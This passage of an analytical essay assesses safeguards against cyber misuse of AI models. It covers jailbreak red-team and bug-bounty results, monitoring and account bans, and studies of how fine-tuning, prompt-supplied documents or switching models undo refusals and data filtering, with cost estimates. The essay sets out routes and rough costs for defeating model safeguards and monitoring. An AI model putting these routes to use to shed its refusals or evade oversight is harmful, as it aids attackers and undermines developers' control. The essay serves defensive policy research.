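| AISI, continued | Fable 5 | About two more days | Sometimes several steps of an attack, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts | Two bypasses, each for a single task |
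| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 5 | About 100 hours | One task completed |
| 10a Labs | Opus 5 | About 16 hours, plus an automated attacker | None |
| Gray Swan | Opus 5 | 150 automated attempts per task | None |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all kinds of attack. This matters because an attacker who needs a new bypass for every task has to keep spending time and effort on them. Trajectory Labs, for instance, spent five days adapting an earlier bypass to the safeguards planned for Fable 5's launch and used it to exploit one Firefox vulnerability.

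The results are less reassuring about determined attackers. AISI's findings were interim, and its testers were still extending their attack when Fable 5 went on sale. Participants in the bug bounty couldn't automate their attempts through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic estimates that their 100,000 attempts took around 1,000 hours, an average of 36 seconds each, so many were probably quick tries. Gray Swan's result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 2% per attempt, assuming attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. An attacker who could make thousands of attempts could succeed even if the rate were far lower.

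The newer cards, for Fable 5.1 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, report no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. "Critical" is the highest grade on the draft scale, so this does not rule out many less severe jailbreaks.

### What the other layers add

In its statement on the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any developer at present. It aims instead to make bypasses either narrow or very expensive, and to detect and stop the attackers who still succeed. OpenAI's layers of safeguards for GPT-5.5 likewise include action against accounts.

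If refusals miss 10% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 5%, only 0.5% get through both, provided the classifier catches the requests that the model failed to refuse as often as it catches other harmful requests. It may well catch them less often, because it processes much of the same text and the same cover story could work on it too.

Monitoring over time can catch attackers whose individual requests all look acceptable. If each request independently has a chance d of exposing the attacker, the chance of detection after n requests is:

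1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If each request has a 0.1% chance of being detected, a single request will almost certainly go unnoticed. The chance of detecting at least one request rises to 63% after 1,000 requests and over 99% after 5,000. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why monitoring is better at stopping a long campaign than at preventing one dangerous answer.

GTG-1002 is the best public evidence that a provider can catch misuse its model fails to refuse. The model accepted the attackers' false story, but the scale of the operation exposed it, and Anthropic closed the accounts. However, Anthropic detected the operation only after several break-ins. It also found signs that the group had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams for longer operations, and closing the AI accounts doesn't remove intruders from those networks.

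Monitoring also reduces honest customers' privacy. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* reports that Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through another company's service. Anthropic says it needs the records to investigate jailbreaks and won't use them to train new models.

The testing results support the claim that layered defences make misuse take more effort, at least for skilled people who can work at it for days or weeks. There is much less evidence about how real attackers respond, such as how many give up, switch to another model or open new accounts after a ban. Published cases can't settle this, because they include only the attackers whom a company has caught.

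## Restoring what training left out

Monitoring and account bans have no effect on attackers who hold a model's weights. A safeguard trained into the model protects against these attackers only to the extent that it is hard to undo. An attacker may also get around the safeguard without undoing it, by giving the model the missing information or using a different model.

### Measuring tamper resistance

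Tamper resistance is the amount of further training or other modification that a safeguard withstands. To measure it, researchers retrain a protected model and record how much text it needs to match an unprotected model of the same design. They can convert the result into money, because training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token:

computing cost ≈ (6 · N · D / R) · P

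N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, R is the number of operations a processor performs in an hour, and P is the price of that hour. If N is 3 billion and D is 1 billion, the retraining takes 18 × 10¹⁸ operations. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an H100, a processor widely used for AI, performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour and costs $4 an hour. At those rates, the retraining would take 15 hours and cost $60.

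The formula leaves out the cost of finding suitable text and of paying someone who knows how to train a model, either of which may exceed the cost of computing. The result also depends on the measure used to compare the retrained model with an unprotected one. The retrained model may match the unprotected one at predicting medical text long before it does so at answering medical questions.

Attackers will choose the easiest route open to them, so making retraining 20 times as expensive achieves little if giving the model a document or switching models was already easier.

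### Undoing a refusal

Refusals are the easier safeguard to remove. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (November 2026), Tian, Li and colleagues fine-tuned five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Before fine-tuning, the models complied with 52% of requests for malicious code, so their refusals were already weak. After fine-tuning, they complied with 95%. Another model judged the answers and nobody checked whether the code worked, so these percentages measure only willingness to comply.

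The training used at most about 310,000 tokens, counting repeats. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on filtered models of similar size used roughly 1,000 times as many and still did not fully restore the missing biology knowledge.

Training examples can undo a refusal without containing the dangerous knowledge. In one of the models, general harmful examples weakened refusals of malicious code requests more than two sets of hacking examples did. The model already had the programming knowledge, and the examples only taught it to comply. Tian and colleagues also found that information about harm survived the training, because a simple detector reading the internal activity of the three models they checked could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly.

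Refusal is a general behaviour, so changing it on a few examples also changes it on other requests. Knowledge carries over less well. A model that learns how one browser arranges its memory does not thereby learn how another does, so the attacker's text has to cover most of what the filter removed.

### Security training that weakens safeguards

A company that wants a better security assistant can also damage a model's safeguards by accident. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) assembled 54,928 instructions and answers on subjects such as malware and phishing, and fine-tuned seven open-weight models on them. Fine-tuning each model took less than two days on one processor. The table gives four of the results. CyberMetric is a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, and prompt injection means using text to make a model ignore its instructions.

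| Model | CyberMetric before | CyberMetric after | Resistance to prompt injection before (0 to 1) | Resistance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3% | 88.5% | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.8% | 88.9% | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.1% | 74.8% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 4.8% | 19.2% | 0.88 | 0.40 |

Knowledge scores rose and safety scores fell for all seven models in every category tested. Phi originally scored 4.8%, far below what guessing would achieve, so much of its gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected format. That explanation is less convincing for Llama 3.1 and Mistral, which started above 70%.

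The safety result is harder to interpret. The collection deliberately includes malicious material, so it can't show what purely defensive training would do. ElZemity and colleagues did not include a comparison model given the same amount of training on another subject, and they leave open how much of the damage came from the malicious examples. Their safety scores also cover problems such as misinformation and excessive output, which have little to do with refusing to help an attacker. A company that fine-tunes a model for security work should still retest the model's refusals.

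### Keeping refusals through harmful training

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer supplies examples and the developer runs the training, which gives the developer a chance to protect the refusals. Tian and colleagues designed a defence for this situation, called SAFEHOLD. It adds two terms to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

total error = error on the customer's examples + 0.6 · change in the first word + 1.0 · error on a complete refusal

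The developer calculates the added terms on eight harmful requests it chose beforehand. The first term keeps the probabilities for the opening word of the answer close to those of the original model. The second trains the model to produce a whole refusal, because an answer that begins as a refusal can still become harmful. One fine-tuned model was at least 90% likely to begin its answer as a refusal on 32 test requests, but it still produced harmful content on 22 of them.

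With the defence in place, the five models complied with 23% of the malicious code requests after harmful training, compared with 95% without the defence and 47% with the best competing method. The defended models also refused few harmless requests and did better on a programming test than the original models.

The result depends heavily on the weights in the formula. The 23% average across the five models rises to about 49% if the developer halves the weight on the complete refusal, and to about 38% if the developer doubles it. If the researchers chose the weight by looking at these same tests, the 23% makes their method look better than it is. They also trained on existing collections of harmful examples, but a determined customer might design examples to defeat the defence.

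Even a perfect version would protect only models that the developer trains. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model using the ordinary formula and leave out the added terms.

### Relearning a filtered subject

The best measurements of how the cost of relearning changes with model size come from biology. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues reported on protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models learn to fill in hidden parts of a protein's sequence, much as a language model predicts words. The researchers removed viral proteins from the pretraining data, then trained the models on the removed proteins. This table shows what it took to match an unfiltered model on one large group of viral proteins. The first two costs are calculated at the study's own rates.

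| Parameters | Operations needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 × 10¹⁸ | $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ | $47 to $79 |

Larger models need more computation to recover what filtering removed, partly because they use more computation per token. Between the two largest models, the total rose three- to sixfold while computation per token rose about fourfold, so the larger model may have needed no more data than the smaller. The amount of data clearly did increase from 150 million to 650 million parameters. Larger models learned faster from each batch of proteins, but filtering had also set them back further.

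The most dangerous part of a subject can take less computation to restore than the average for the whole subject suggests. In the 650-million-parameter model, proteins from viruses that the researchers class as pathogens of concern took less than half as much computation to restore as the group in the table.

Some of the lost ability also came back without the removed data. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using only non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap on viral proteins, and 33% on a second set of tests. An unfiltered model with the same extra training stayed ahead. Similarly, Claude Opus 5 became much better at exploiting software without deliberate training on cyber tasks.

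Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of retraining could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. This is possible, but their largest model is far too small to establish it, and they trained only one model of each kind. They also estimate that a single retraining attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, which have more than twice as many parameters as their largest model, would cost less than $100.

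### Training against the removed text

Filtering keeps a subject out of training, but the discarded documents can still be useful to a developer. In their November 2026 paper, Glarou and Jaggi used them to make the subject harder to relearn. They pretrained models on filtered web text and, after every 50 ordinary steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting the discarded medical documents. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are:

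ordinary step: new parameters = old parameters − η · (gradient on the kept text)

suppression step: new parameters = old parameters + c · η · (gradient on the removed text)

Here η is the size of an ordinary step, and c, which was 3 or 5 in the main experiments, makes the suppression step larger. Moving against the gradient reduces the prediction error, and moving along it increases the error. The ordinary steps between suppression steps repair most of the damage to other subjects.

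The next table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model does. RMU, the older unlearning method, was applied after pretraining on filtered text.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
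| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the largest model, suppression raised the retraining requirement to 20 times that of document filtering. Before retraining, RMU had left the same model with a larger error on medical questions, but its effect disappeared after 150,000 tokens. A low score immediately after training is therefore poor evidence of tamper resistance.

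The factor of 20 applies to a very small starting point of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. By the formula above, one H100 could train a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens in less than a minute. Because 100,000 tokens can't contain much medical knowledge, the filtered model was probably recovering the vocabulary and style of medical papers more than the facts in them. On medical questions, the advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

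Document filtering alone also became slightly easier to undo as these models grew, whereas in the protein study filtering became harder to undo with size. These experiments do not establish which trend would hold for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Suppression would be riskier with hacking than with medicine. It increased the models' errors on biology, the subject closest to medicine that the researchers wanted to keep, by somewhat more than filtering did. The subject closest to hacking is programming. If a filter wrongly removes a manual on memory management, the model misses a useful document, but suppression would train the model to get the manual's contents wrong. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge this danger and tested no cyber material.

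### Blocking the route back

One method has been tested on cyber knowledge. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finished model and trains a disposable copy on the forbidden subject to see which internal units become more active. It then adjusts the real model so that those units operate in a range where small changes hardly affect their output. Training uses these small effects to determine how to change a model, so an attacker's training has little effect on those units.

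After a short retraining attack, a 7-billion-parameter model with this protection answered 30.2% of WMDP's cyber questions correctly, compared with 43.8% for an unprotected model. Guessing would be expected to score 25%, so the protected model's margin over guessing was about 28% of the unprotected model's.

The attack was probably too mild to be a good test, because RMU held its score to 32.5% under it, and other researchers have undone RMU with little training. The new method's lead over its best competitor was less than one percentage point, which could be chance.

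### Adding security knowledge to a general model

Projects that build security assistants give a better idea of how much text real cyber training takes. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) continued the pretraining of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 11.7 billion tokens of filtered web text and 0.85 billion tokens from selected sources, including security frameworks, tool manuals and accounts of penetration tests. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, a similar project, used 5.1 billion tokens.

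| Text added to Qwen3-8B | Tokens | Average score on security tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80.81% |
| Web text | 11.7 billion | 82.66% |
| Selected sources | 0.85 billion | 84.45% |
| Both | 12.55 billion | 84.56% |

The selected sources produced nearly all of the gain with about a fourteenth as much text as the web collection. By the cost formula, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 0.85 billion tokens would cost about $140 on rented processors, and training it on both collections would cost about $2,000. These rough figures cover only computing, and collecting, cleaning and testing the material took a research team much more effort.

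RedSage is an imperfect guide to how much training an attacker would need. Qwen3 already had a lot of security knowledge, so a model with filtered pretraining data would start with less and might need more text. On the other hand, an attacker may want only one narrow skill, which might take less text. The tests in the table also measure security knowledge more than hacking skill.

One argument for filtering is weaker in computer security than in biology. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that a shortage of good training text would stop some attackers in biology, but defenders in computer security publish so much for one another that Suryanto and colleagues gathered their whole collection from public sources. Zhuo and colleagues point out that few records of complex real attacks exist, so an attacker who wants a model to finish difficult exploits might have to train it on exercises as well as text.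 None of these studies measured the cost of such training.

### Supplying the knowledge at run time

An attacker can also skip the training and put the missing documents in the prompt, which almost closed the gap in O'Brien and colleagues' biology tests. The only extra computation is reading the added text with each request. Suppression during pretraining may offer no defence against this, since it makes a subject slower to learn but may leave the model able to understand a passage in the prompt. Neither Glarou and Jaggi nor the protein study tested this attack, though the protein study lists it as a possible option that might need fewer resources.

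In hacking, giving a model the documents its training left out probably works better for known flaws, where one short public report may be enough, than for new ones. Developing a new exploit involves many decisions, and an attacker who doesn't know which document the model needs can't supply it. A model with a search tool can look for the document itself, but it has to identify what information it lacks.

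The developer of a hosted model can limit what its search tool returns, but someone who runs a model at home has no such limit. Researchers could measure how much protection filtering the training data still provides by giving a model trained on filtered data and one trained on unfiltered data the same library of exploitation manuals and the same recently discovered flaws, then counting the working exploits each produces. If the counts were close, filtering would be protecting people only from attackers who don't supply such a library.

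### Switching to another model

The simplest way around a filtered model is to use one whose developer didn't filter the training data. Attackers can switch models as Hugging Face did. A filter on one open-weight model therefore protects people only as far as that model would otherwise be better at hacking than every unfiltered alternative. If five developers release equally capable models and four of them filter their data, attackers will use the fifth.

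Hosted models lead open-weight models by less than a year. In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the best models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. In December, Peter Haigh of the NCSC cited an estimate of four to six months. The ranges overlap so much that they aren't evidence of a narrowing gap.

Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between August and November 2026. These dates are only illustrative, because the lag is an average over many tasks and does not predict when a model will complete a particular one.

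### What a delay is worth

Supporters of these safeguards can reply that they only ever expected to delay attackers. A delay of several months gives defenders time to find and repair flaws in their software using the strongest models before attackers have models as capable. Defenders with access to the best hosted models can keep this advantage for as long as open models lag behind, because by the time open models match today's hosted ones, the hosted ones will have improved again.

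How much this is worth depends on how fast defenders work. If they repair a fraction r of the remaining flaws each month, the share left after m months is:

(1 − r)ᵐ

If r is 15%, 52% of the flaws remain after four months and 32% after seven, so attackers who get the same ability later will find much less to exploit. If r is 2%, 92% remain after four months and 87% after seven, so the delay achieves little. These rates are invented, and the real ones surely differ between a browser that updates itself and a factory controller that nobody has updated for years. A repair counts only once people install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was.

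The reply is a good argument for keeping the weights of the most capable models private and giving defenders early access, but a weaker one for filtering. Open-weight developers need four to seven months to catch up, and removing text from a hosted model's training data doesn't slow them down. Filtering could even waste the delay, because defenders who use the filtered model would lack the knowledge just as attackers do.

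Filtering an open-weight model's training data adds some delay, but the measured retraining runs take hours or days of computing. An inexperienced attacker may need months to prepare the data and learn how to train a model, or may never manage it. But only one person has to succeed, since a skilled attacker can share a retrained model online with people who could never have made it, as ElZemity and colleagues warn. If restoring a model cost $2,000 and 1,000 people used it, that would be $2 each. A jailbreak of a hosted model spreads less easily because the developer can block it once it becomes known.

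Even when someone retrains a model to restore the filtered knowledge, criminals are delayed because they have to find the restored model, trust it and run it on suitable hardware. The restored copy may still be worse than a model trained without filtering. The benefits of filtering are most likely to outweigh its drawbacks when an open-weight model would otherwise be clearly the best available to attackers, because they then have nothing equally good to use during the retraining.
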